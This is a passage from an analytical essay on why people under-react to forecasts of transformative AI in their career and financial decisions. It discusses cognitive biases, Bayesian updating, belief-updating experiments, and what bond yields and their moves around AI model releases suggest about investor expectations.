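Real differences in exposure could produce the same result. Heavy users may be more likely to expect a major impact on themselves because AI will change their jobs more. Hartley and colleagues found that workers in occupations more exposed to AI put their chance of losing their job because of it at 21% on average, compared with 16% in less exposed occupations. Ford replies that greater exposure should raise concern among all heavy users, but heavy use made no difference among people who expected no major impact on workers in general. This is weak evidence, since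 people who think AI won't matter much to workers have little reason to think it will matter to them. Ford accepts that he can't fully separate exposure from salience without detailed data on people's tasks.

Even with better data, the comparison couldn't rule out motivated reasoning, because it and salience might both affect the translation rate. If seeing AI at work raised the rate by 0.15 and motivated reasoning lowered it by 0.05, heavy users would still have a rate 0.10 higher. Ford's result would then mean only that salience had the larger effect.

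Ford acknowledges that people were not randomly assigned to use AI. Those who already thought AI would affect them may have paid more attention to it. Later surveys find that people who use AI for more hours are more afraid of losing their jobs, but these surveys did not randomly assign AI use either. In the British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, trying generative AI did not raise people's sense of personal risk. This counts against the salience explanation, although a short session may be less memorable than months of watching AI do one's job. A stronger test would give AI tools to a random selection of workers for several months, and ask all the workers before and after about their own jobs and other people's.

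### Misjudging exponential growth

A worker may know how fast AI is improving and still misjudge where that will lead. Suppose AI can now complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. It rises by an hour in the first six months, and someone who expects the same rise every six months will predict 11-hour tasks after five years, or about a day and a half of work. But if the doubling continues, the length will reach 1,024 hours, or about half a working year. Halfway through the period, the prediction would be 6 hours and the actual length 32, so the error would look much smaller than it later becomes.

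People underestimate exponential growth even with the numbers in front of them. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend series that grew by a constant factor. In a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, the number five places further on is about 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give an answer less than a tenth of the correct one, which here would be below 2,200. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

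*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) looks for the same error in surveys that asked Americans what interest rate a set of loan repayments implied. If someone borrows $1,000 and repays $1,200 in 12 equal monthly instalments, the annual rate is about 35%, not the 20% that people might expect, because the borrower pays back part of the loan every month and so owes only about half of it on average. Households that underestimated such rates by more tended to borrow more and save less than otherwise similar households.

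If this bias affects plans for AI, people should respond more to a forecast of what AI will be able to do in 2031 than to the doubling time that implies it. Menon and Zhang's experiment suggests that a forecast alone wouldn't be enough, because people's expectations hardly changed even when they were given a date and didn't have to extrapolate. The bias also leads to a bad forecast only if exponential growth continues. If AI progress slows sharply, someone who assumed linear growth because they didn't understand compounding may be closer to the truth than someone who calculated correctly.

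### Hiding a worry that others share

People often take their cue from those around them, which can mislead them when everyone does it. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold one view but believe most others hold a different one, because nobody says what they think.

In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent (*Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*). Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors who ignored it, only 10% did. Other groups contained three ordinary students and no actors. If each of these students had been as likely to report the smoke as a student who was alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone did in only 38%. Each student apparently tried to look calm, saw that the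 other two looked calm, and concluded that there was no emergency.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, applied this experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that no single event would make it socially acceptable to react to AGI before it arrived. The same thing that happened in the smoke-filled room could easily happen in an office. If six in ten colleagues privately expect AI to shrink their department but none mentions it, each will think almost nobody else is worried. They may then decide they are overreacting, or keep their view but feel foolish acting on it.

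The Boston economists found that 60% of American workers expected AI-related cuts in their industry, so such expectations are common, at least when people answer in private. The economists did not ask these workers how many of their colleagues they thought agreed with them, which would show whether they underestimate how common their view is (pluralistic ignorance). If they guessed 20%, for example, researchers could tell a random half of them the true figure and see whether that made them more likely to discuss AI at work or look for training.

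Conformity can also produce short timelines. In a circle of friends who all expect AGI by 2030, someone who privately expects it in 2060 has a reason to keep quiet. The smoke experiment is probably a better guide to what people say about AI than to what they do about it. A student can take months to decide whether to apply for a different course, and she doesn't have to tell her classmates, whereas the students in the experiment had only a few minutes to act and other people in the room could see them.

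### Beliefs and actions in ordinary finance

These explanations all concern what people believe or admit. But people often barely act on beliefs they hold sincerely and state openly, even about subjects as ordinary as the stock market.

In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (2021), Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues surveyed a large group of wealthy American investors about the returns they expected and matched the answers with records of their holdings. Investors who expected a return one percentage point higher held about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares.

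This response is small by the standards of financial theory. In the simplest textbook model, the best share of a portfolio to hold in equities is their expected return above that of a safe investment, divided by the product of the investor's risk aversion and the variance of returns. With a risk aversion of 4, a common assumption, and an annual standard deviation of 20% (a variance of 0.04), one extra percentage point of expected return should raise the share by 0.01 / (4 × 0.04), or about 6 percentage points. The investors' response was roughly a ninth of that. Taxes, trading costs and careless survey answers may each explain part of the gap. Careless answers make any link between beliefs and behaviour look weaker than it is.

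Giglio and colleagues found that the response was weaker for some investors than others. It varied with their wealth and confidence, how much attention they paid to their portfolios and how often they traded. They also found that a change in an investor's beliefs did not predict *when* she would trade, but when she did, it affected what she bought or sold and how much.

Career plans may work in a similar way, with fewer opportunities to act. An investor can sell shares on any weekday, but a medical student makes one large decision when she enrols and perhaps another when she chooses a speciality. If she comes to expect transformative AI in between, her new belief may have no visible effect for several years, and then influence which speciality she picks. A survey in the meantime would show that she was worried but had not changed her plan, much like an investor who has become pessimistic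 about shares but has not yet got round to selling any.

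## Is "it sounds too weird" a good reason to reject a forecast?

Some people reject a forecast of transformative AI simply because it sounds weird, which they can do even if they don't dislike the forecast and have no plan to protect. This is called the weirdness heuristic. Most strange predictions fail, so weirdness is a reasonable basis for a low starting probability. But it is a mistake to lower the probability again for weirdness after looking at the evidence, because that counts the same doubt twice.

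### Wireless earphones and video calls

One argument against the heuristic is that familiar technology used to sound strange. In 2009 someone might have imagined wireless earphones that worked as well as wired ones, and in 2016 Apple released some. In the early 2000s a child whose father went abroad to work might not see his face for months, but by 2010 families could make video calls on their phones. If such things can go from fantasy to routine in about a decade, perhaps people shouldn't reject short timelines just because they sound weird.

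Both examples are successes. Someone with an equally lively imagination could have pictured flying cars and been wrong. Suppose that five of 100 technologies that sounded weird in 2005 were common by 2015, compared with 40 of 100 that sounded ordinary. Weirdness would then have been good evidence that a technology would not become common by 2015, even though anyone could still write a persuasive essay about the five exceptions.

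The examples weren't very strange either. In 2009, shops already sold wireless headsets and people already made video calls on computers. A forecaster only had to expect existing products to get better. Transformative AI would change who or what does most of the world's work, so the success of wireless earphones is weak evidence about it.

A better reply to the heuristic is that a future without upheaval can sound strange too. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another thousand years, it would be about 400 million times its present size. If growth stopped soon, the last two centuries of growth would be a brief exception in human history. Both are hard to picture, so something weird probably has to happen eventually. But this doesn't help the medical student much, because she needs to know about the years up to 2073, and ordinary growth could easily last that long.

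### How often would "absurd" have to be wrong?

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that over the last few centuries, people would have predicted the future better by saying "I don't know" than by ruling out whatever seemed absurd.

Yudkowsky accepted that a sense of absurdity is often useful, for example in rejecting a claim that an egg unscrambled itself. He thought it misleads people when they have better information, such as a calculation showing that a helium balloon will rise although most objects fall. They may also ignore statistical findings that clash with a simple rule, such as "medicine cures". He thought it also misleads them about the distant future, because what seems normal changes a great deal in 50 years. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest faced a fraud charge, partly for saying that people would soon be able to transmit the human voice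 across the Atlantic, which engineers did in 1915.

De Forest is another hand-picked success. A commenter on the essay raised this objection and recalled a list of predictions from 1900, of which perhaps half had come true.

Yudkowsky's claim depends on how many "absurd" predictions come true. Suppose three forecasters consider the same ten strange claims. We can score each forecaster by multiplying the probabilities they gave to what happened. The table shows each score multiplied by 1,000 to make it easier to read.

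| Probability given to every claim | Score if one of the ten comes true | Score if three of the ten come true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% ("absurd") | 9.1 | 0.0009 |
| 10% ("unlikely") | 39 | 0.48 |
| 50% ("I don't know") | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Suppose one forecaster calls ten claims absurd, giving each a 1% chance, and another says "I don't know", giving each 50%. If one of the ten comes true, the first forecaster was much too confident, but still gave the actual set of outcomes about nine times the probability that the second did. In general, "I don't know" does better only if more than about 15% of the claims come true. If "absurd" means 0.1% instead of 1%, that threshold falls to about 10%.

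Yudkowsky gave no count of this kind, so his claim is unproven. The table does support the weaker claim that strangeness can justify a forecast of 10% without justifying one of 1%. A forecaster who says 1% does very badly if strange things happen more often than he thinks.

### The case for ignoring arguments one can't refute

In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a security guard who hears noises at night. They are nearly always the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but he is useless because he would miss a real burglar. Similarly, an expert who says that no new technology will change everything may have an excellent record because such technologies are rare.

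Such experts can also make other people too confident. Someone who is 99.9% sure that nothing will change may hear several experts agree and become 99.999% sure. If the experts all relied on the same rule of thumb, she has learned nothing and should have stayed at 99.9%. Ten economists who say that AI won't transform work because new technologies never do are hardly more informative than one.

Alexander has also defended refusing to be persuaded. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox ancient history and finding it obviously correct, then finding the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Other unorthodox historians convinced him just as easily of theories that contradicted Velikovsky's. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in this field and should believe the professors, since a convincing argument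 is no evidence if false arguments are just as convincing as true ones.

The trainee actuary may be in the same position when he reads a long essay predicting superintelligence. He can't refute it, but he might not be able to refute a good essay on the other side either. In *leogao's shortform*, the forum user leogao recalls being confused when people didn't accept a very straightforward argument, and later finding they had been right to trust their rules of thumb. leogao adds that relying on them is almost always reasonable, but makes people miss the rare case that matters.

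This defence works best for arguments that a person cannot check. The actuary can check some claims about AI himself, for instance by giving an AI system last year's pension valuation and comparing its answer with the real one. Believing the professors also protects him less than it protected Alexander, because experts on AI disagree with each other. Even the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's cautious panel imply roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039, so deferring to them would still give him a forecast that many people would call weird.

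Some sceptics object to the kind of evidence behind a forecast, not to how weird it sounds. A comment on the forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggests that many machine-learning researchers doubt that abstract arguments can support strong conclusions without more direct data. Such a researcher should change her mind when the data arrive, but someone who objects to the conclusion because it sounds weird may find the data weird too.

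Everyone has to rely on judgements of absurdity sometimes. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Alexander defends his mockery of a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. He could have calculated the cost, but he would have had to assume that the Saudis had no secret way to build ten times more cheaply. His only argument for that assumption was that the alternative was absurd.

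Alexander suggests some checks instead. People can write down their predictions, and if a third of the things they gave a 1% chance happen, they are dismissing claims too quickly. They can also ask why anyone would make the claim if it were false. AI companies want investment, which explains why they would promise a transformation whether or not one was coming. That motive is a weaker explanation for why a panel that includes economists and outside forecasters takes the possibility seriously. He admits that guessing at motives is unreliable.

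### Earlier predictions about AI

People have both overestimated and underestimated AI. Among the overestimates, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Decades later, executives and engineers promised driverless cars everywhere well before the cars were ready.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists long after 2021. A student who took his advice would have turned down a career that was still there when she would have qualified. Hinton's argument also left out the other work radiologists do, so hospitals could have kept needing them even if he had been right about the technology.

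Some forecasts fail mainly because they get the timing wrong. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by September at the latest, which didn't happen. But by Anthropic's own count, its AI wrote more than 80% of the code that the company adopted in May 2026, eight months after his deadline. This figure covers only one company's code, so it doesn't show that he was right, but calling his prediction premature would have been more accurate than dismissing it as absurd.

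People who rejected forecasts for sounding too weird would also have made mistakes. In 2018 the best AI systems couldn't pass a science test for American 13-year-olds. In 2025 AI systems solved enough problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, to earn a gold medal. Most people in 2018 would probably have laughed at a forecast of that result.

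These cases don't give a success rate, because nobody picked them at random. To calculate one, researchers would need to list every forecast from some past year that a named technology would transform the economy within a decade, and count how many came true in time. Perhaps 2% did, but that is a guess.

### Counting the same doubt twice

Suppose the trainee actuary accepts that guess and starts with a 2% chance of transformative AI within ten years. This is his prior, the probability he holds before seeing new evidence. He then learns that AI systems have been completing steadily longer tasks for several years. The likelihood ratio determines how much he should change his estimate. It is how many times more probable this evidence is if the forecast is true than if it is false.

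Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 forecasts as strange as this one are true. Suppose also that evidence this good turns up for half of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 10. Then 10 true forecasts and 49 false ones will have such evidence, so a forecast with it has a 17% chance of being true (10 in 59). If the evidence turned up for only 1% of the false ones, the ratio would be 50 and the chance would be about 51%.

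Odds make the calculation quicker. A 2% probability is odds of 2 to 98. Multiplying by 10 gives 20 to 98, or 17%, and multiplying by 50 gives 100 to 98, or 51%.

Now suppose the actuary reaches 17%, feels this is still a weird thing to believe, and divides the odds by ten. He is back at 2%, as if he had never seen the evidence. But he had already allowed for the weirdness when he started at 2% instead of 50%. If he does this every time, no piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 or less will raise his estimate.

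The actuary may still be right to stop short of 17%, because the evidence may be weaker than it looks. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the tests of AI's abilities are flawed, and that flawed tests would give this result half the time whether or not the forecast was true. The result would then appear for 14% of false forecasts instead of 5% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%). The likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 3.6, and he should raise his estimate from 2% to only 7%.

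*The importance of being conservative* shows that people become too confident when they treat unreliable data as reliable or overlapping evidence as independent. If two forecasters who worked separately each provide evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, the actuary should move from 2% to 67%. If one copied the other, he should stop at 17%. Many people with short timelines have read the same essays and looked at the same charts, so their agreement, like that of the ten economists, is weaker evidence than it seems. The article concludes that cautious updating may be a sensible correction, because people often don't know how unreliable their evidence is or how much it overlaps.

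Unlike another objection that the forecast sounds weird, this kind of doubt is about something the actuary can investigate. If he thinks the tests are flawed and someone publishes better ones, he can use the new results to reassess the forecast.

### People who can foresee being more worried

People who reject a forecast can often say what would change their minds. An actuary might say that he will take transformative AI seriously once he sees an AI system complete a pension valuation without help. If he expects to see that, he should already take transformative AI somewhat seriously.

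By a basic rule of probability, the average of a person's possible future beliefs, weighted by their likelihood, must equal the person's present belief. Suppose someone gives a forecast a 30% chance of coming true and thinks next year's evidence has an even chance of raising that estimate to 50%. If it doesn't rise, it must fall to 10%, because the average of 50% and 10% is 30%. If they instead expected the estimate to stay at 30% whenever it didn't rise, their average future estimate would be 40%, so their estimate should already be 40% today.

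Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, applies the rule to the fear that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, but it also works for timelines. Under the rule, the chance that a probability will grow *x*-fold can't be more than 1 in *x*. Someone at 1%, for example, can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%, because a 10% chance of being at 10% already accounts for the whole 1%.

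Suppose the actuary gives the forecast a 2% chance of being right, sees a 50% chance that by 2030 AI will complete a valuation without help, and thinks this would raise his estimate to 30%. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 50% chance of moving to 30% means his estimate should be at least 15% today. Either he should be more worried now, or he is overestimating how likely the valuation is or how much it would change his estimate.

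Carlsmith made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. If nearly all the risk came from such AI, his estimates implied a risk of about 8% once it existed (5 / 65). On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that if he faced such a system, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. He thinks he had accepted the arguments without feeling that they were about the real world. When he later used new AI systems, they alarmed him, even though they were about as good as he had expected.

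People can follow the rule and still predict which way their estimates will move. Carlsmith borrows an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace, in which someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign a mile ahead will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her. Her risk of dying is therefore 8%, and there is an 80% chance that it will rise to 10% when no sign appears. The rise is predictable but small, and it is balanced by a 20% chance that her risk will drop to zero.

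Similarly, someone who expects AGI but thinks it will probably turn out well can expect to grow a little more worried as AGI approaches and then much less worried afterwards. If their estimate of the chance that it turns out badly jumps from 8% to 50% merely because AI has progressed as they predicted, something was wrong with either the old estimate or the new one.

The actuary can't use the rule to decide whether to trust his present or future reaction. Carlsmith gives the example of people who are afraid of flying. They know they will overestimate the chance of a crash once they are on board, so they shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more than his present self, because his future self will have seen more. But people also get used to AI quickly. When the actuary finally watches an AI system complete a valuation, he may decide, perhaps correctly,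 that valuations were never the difficult part of his job.

Carlsmith also warns against using the rule to defend an old number. Someone who casually said 0.1% last year and now thinks 10% is right should admit the error and adopt the new estimate. Most people have never worked out what they would believe after every possible piece of news, so they have no careful earlier estimate to be consistent with.

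### How far people move in experiments

Psychologists have long tested whether people revise their beliefs by the right amount. In the classic experiments, participants know the mix of colours in two bags of poker chips, see some chips drawn from one bag, and estimate how likely it is that they came from each. In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (1966), Phillips and Edwards found that people usually revised their estimates less than they should have. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), Edwards estimated that people needed two to five observations to change their minds as much as one should have.

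Phillips and Edwards also noticed that the shortfall was smaller when each observation was less informative. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested this with much weaker evidence. They showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades than diamonds and the other with more diamonds than spades. People changed their beliefs about which deck the card came from too little when the decks were very different and too much when the decks were nearly the same, treating the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was.

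In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues fitted a formula to their results. If *S* is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, people on average behave as if *S* were 0.88 × *S*^0.76. The formula gives *S* itself at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. People overreact to evidence weaker than that and underreact to stronger evidence. The table applies the formula to the actuary, who starts at 2%.

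| True likelihood ratio | Ratio as people would treat it | Where he should end up | Where he would end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 17% | 10% |
| 50 | 12 | 51% | 20% |

This is only an illustration, because the participants saw cards, not news about AI, and in the published experiments they started from probabilities between 25% and 50%. If the pattern carries over, people who start as strong sceptics would change their minds much too little in response to strong evidence, even if they had no special aversion to weird ideas.

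Small overreactions can also add up. If the actuary reads ten independent pieces of news, each with a true ratio of 1.1, he should move from 2% to 5%. If he overreacts to each one as the formula predicts, he will reach 8%. AI news arrives almost every day and most of it reveals little about the 2030s, so people who follow it closely may change their minds too often.

Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in more realistic settings. They asked basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after each change in the score. The fans overreacted to baskets early in the game, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets near the end. Prices in betting markets and in the market for options on American shares also moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near.

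The pattern in the table isn't universal. Bastianello and Imas (2026) argue in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* that people judge evidence by several features and neglect some of them. Neglecting one feature produces the pattern, but neglecting several can make people overreact to strong evidence as well as weak. Aoki and colleagues found that workers barely changed their forecasts after reading a figure for job replacement. The workers may have been underreacting to strong evidence or responding sensibly to an unexplained number. The card experiments can't settle which, because nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of a forecast about AI.

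### How forecasts of AI have moved

Forecasters who specialise in AI have had to revise their forecasts in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The AI Futures Project, already known for short timelines, was surprised by how fast AI research had sped up by November. But on Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general" AI moved later between 2025 and 2026.

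AI can beat expectations on benchmarks while the Metaculus question stays open, because a single system has to pass all of the question's tests.

A forecaster's median date for AGI can also move later without any news of slower progress. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance each year that AGI will arrive, if it hasn't already, which puts her median about three years away. If a year passes without AGI and her estimate stays at 20% a year, her median is still about three years away, so the date has moved a year later. If it had moved only six months later, that would mean she had become more confident of fast progress.

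Her probability for a fixed date shows more clearly what she has learned. At the start, she would have given a 67% chance of AGI within five years. After a year without AGI, four years remain and the chance is 59%. She should have expected this drop, because there was a 20% chance that AGI would arrive that year, raising her probability to 100%, and an 80% chance that it would fall to 59%. The weighted average of the two is 67%.

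Augenblick and colleagues use a test that could show whether AI forecasters react too strongly to news, even if nobody knows the right forecast. When people revise their beliefs correctly, the average movement in their beliefs should equal the average fall in their uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability *p*, and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*). If a forecaster at 30% is equally likely to move to 50% or 10%, the movement is 0.2², or 0.04, either way. Her uncertainty is 0.21 now and will be 0.25 or 0.09 afterwards, an average of 0.17, so it also falls by 0.04 on average.

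By contrast, a forecaster who goes from 30% to 50% and back again, twice, has moved by 0.16 in total (the sum of her squared changes) and is no more certain than when she began. She may just have received conflicting news. But if hundreds of forecasters did the same on many questions about AI, it would be strong evidence that they were overreacting to each new release. If they moved too little for the certainty they gained, it would suggest they had updated too slowly.

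## Do financial markets take transformative AI seriously?

Sceptics cite financial markets as evidence that informed people with money at stake don't expect transformative AI soon. Investors can lose a fortune if they are wrong about the next 30 years, whereas forecasters risk little more than their reputations. Interest rates do suggest that investors as a group are far from certain that a transformation is near, but today's rates are compatible with a substantial chance of one. Bond yields have also tended to fall around the release of new AI models, for reasons that economists still dispute.

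*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), for example, made the sceptics' argument by describing a one-year interest rate of 1.2% after inflation as "utterly at odds" with AGI arriving within 20 years. A one-year rate mostly reflects expectations for the coming year, so it was poor evidence about 2043. The 30-year rate, which the paper put at 1.6%, was more relevant.

### Why short timelines should raise interest rates

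A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. Its yield is the annual return from buying it at today's price and holding it until the borrower repays. When the price rises, the yield falls, because the buyer pays more for the same repayments. The real interest rate is the return after inflation. The US government sells some bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure real rates fairly directly. The trainee actuary might use such yields to work out how much a pension fund needs today to pay pensions in 2056.

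*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that these yields should rise if investors expect transformative AI, whether they think it will go well or badly. The two extreme outcomes it considers are world economic growth above 30% a year and human extinction.

Someone who expects to be much richer in 2040 has less reason to save today, because an extra $1,000 will matter less to her then. Someone who expects to be dead by 2040 will have no use for the money at all. Both will want to save less or borrow more. If enough people do this, savings become scarce, and borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate to attract them. In the simplest model:

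real interest rate = impatience + (risk-aversion coefficient × expected growth) + annual risk of extinction

Impatience is how strongly people prefer to consume now, even if they will be no richer later. Growth means growth in consumption per person. The coefficient measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When someone's consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar to them falls to a half if the coefficient is 1 and to a quarter if it is 2. With a coefficient of 2, one extra percentage point of expected growth adds two points to the real interest rate. An extra percentage point of annual extinction risk adds one point to the rate.

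Chow and colleagues give an example with a coefficient of 1 and impatience of 1%. Growth of 1% a year then produces a real interest rate of 2%, while growth of 30% produces a rate of 31%.

Uncertainty about growth lowers the real interest rate because it leads people to save more as a precaution. In a common version of the model, it lowers the rate by half the variance of growth times the square of the coefficient. With a coefficient of 2, raising the standard deviation of growth from 2 to 10 percentage points lowers the rate by about 1.9 points, which almost cancels the 2-point rise from one extra point of expected growth.

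Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked bonds and with professional forecasts for 89 countries. Real rates tended to be higher where forecasters expected faster growth. But in modern data, forecasters have never expected growth anywhere near 30% in any country, so the evidence comes from much smaller differences in expected growth.

They also describe cases where fast growth would not raise rates. If people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', growth that lifts everyone equally leaves an extra dollar as valuable as before. The same is true if AI keeps creating new things worth buying. A 50-year-old who expects someone to invent an expensive treatment that adds 20 healthy years has a good reason to save for it, however rich she expects to be. Extinction risk would still raise rates in both cases.

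Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless. Faster growth might raise companies' profits, but it would also raise the interest rate investors use to value those profits.

### What the level of interest rates rules out

In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%. He said this was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms, and far from what he would expect if investors were confident of 30% growth in the next few decades. He also said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5% growth. By 23 November the rate had reached 3.19%, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026).

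A real interest rate of about 3% is consistent with investors seeing a substantial chance of near-term transformative AI, though not with near-certainty. Bond buyers care most about the futures in which they will need the money, so the possibility of great wealth or extinction has little influence on what they will pay. Suppose the real rate is 2% without transformative AI and 31% once it arrives, as in Chow and colleagues' example. Suppose also that it will arrive either in exactly 15 years or not in the next 30. A promise of $1 in 30 years is worth 55 cents today if transformative AI doesn't arrive, and about one cent if it does. If investors think there is a 30% chance that it will arrive, they will pay about 39 cents, which gives a yield of 3.2%.

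| Chance that transformative AI arrives in 15 years | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 15.6% |

As investors become more confident that transformative AI is coming, the yield rises slowly at first and becomes extraordinarily high only when they are close to certain. The current yield doesn't show that investors give transformative AI a 30% chance, because nobody knows what the rate would be without AI. If that rate would be 3%, they may be giving AI almost no weight.

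Many other things also move interest rates. Another *US-Anleihen* (2026) report, from 17 November, attributes that month's jump in real yields to investors expecting the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise its own interest rate. AI can also raise rates without anyone expecting a transformation, because a company that borrows to build a data centre only has to believe that customers will pay for it. Horwich (2026) explains in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that investment in data centres is pushing rates up, although weaker investment in housing is offsetting this for now.

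In the first version of their argument, a 2023 forum post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or investors were badly mistaken. The argument was stronger then, because a 30-year rate of 1.6% was harder to reconcile with a large chance of upheaval. Investors could also stay mistaken for some time. A fund manager who expects transformative AI soon could bet that real rates will rise, but she profits only once other investors agree with her, and her clients may withdraw their money first.

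### Bond yields around the release of new AI models

Economists can avoid some of these problems by studying changes in rates instead of their level. If investors learn something about AI's future from a new model, yields should move around its release. Other news will also move yields, but over many releases those effects should roughly cancel out.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) took this approach. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

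To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured how yields moved around them. They also corrected for having tested many bonds. Movements as large as the real ones would occur by chance about 4% of the time when they looked at 15 trading days on either side of each release, and 13% when they looked at 30. Another test, which allows for companies timing their releases in response to each other, gave weaker results.

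They then used Metaculus forecasts to separate good news about AI progress from bad. Around 17 of the releases, the site's median date for the first general AI system moved earlier, and yields fell clearly. The probability of such a large movement by chance was below 1% in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one. Around the other 13 releases, the median date moved later, and yields did not change by more than chance could explain.

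In the shorter window, yields also tended to fall further when the Metaculus date moved further forward, but this pattern largely disappeared in the longer window.

In the simplest model, news that makes fast growth more likely should raise yields. Yields fell instead, which Andrews called "very, very surprising" in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*.

The study has limits. AI companies released models so often that every trading day in 2025 fell within 30 trading days of a release. Andrews and Farboodi used a statistical model to divide each day's movement among the overlapping releases, but this method assumes that their effects simply add up. Yields also started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the average release. Some outsiders test models early, so news may have leaked, but something unrelated to AI could also have moved yields in those weeks.

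In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances to the economy had faded. They measured changes from the day before each AI release to the day after, a much narrower window than Andrews and Farboodi used. Across 26 release dates, four estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points, or about one basis point per release. This may be so much smaller than Andrews and Farboodi's result because leaks moved rates before the narrow windows opened, or because unrelated news moved them during the wider windows. Over the same decade, the natural rate rose by about a percentage point, and Christensen and Rudebusch found no sign that AI releases had caused the rise.

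### Two readings of the same result

The September 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's study covered only releases in 2023 and 2024. In the abstract, they interpreted the falling yields as a sign that investors expected slower consumption growth, or thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or an end to scarcity less likely. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* quoted the abstract and answered the question in the title with "No".

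In the 2026 version, yields still fall, but Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. If investors thought AI would only make a few technology companies richer, a new model might move those companies' share prices but should have little effect on government bonds. A reaction in bonds suggests that investors expect AI to affect the whole economy. The blunt "No" answers the narrower question of whether investors expect AI to make most people much richer.

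Both readings hold only if the releases caused the falls. One reason to doubt this is that Andrews and Farboodi found no clear reaction in the US stock market as a whole or in shares of Nvidia, whose chips several AI companies use. But share prices swing much more than bond yields from day to day, and those swings may have hidden a real effect.

### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

The simplest explanation is that investors expect slower growth, perhaps because they think people will lose their jobs to AI. Using a coefficient of 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points, so investors who expected 2% growth in 2022 would now expect only about 0.5%. This is hard to reconcile with how much companies are investing in AI. Andrews and Farboodi report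 that *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that this investment, together with industry forecasts, implies high expected growth, though with great uncertainty.

Investors might instead have come to think extreme outcomes less likely. A bond is worth nothing to its owner if humanity is extinct or everyone has everything they want, so a lower chance of either makes bonds more valuable. To explain the falls this way, the average release would have to lower the annual chance by about 0.098 percentage points, or 2.9 points over all 30 releases. Since the chance can't fall below zero, it must have been at least 2.9% a year in late 2022, which implies a nearly 60% chance of extinction or an end to scarcity within 30 years. In the simplest model, that alone would have kept the real rate near 3%, but the 30-year real rate was only 1.6% in May 2023.

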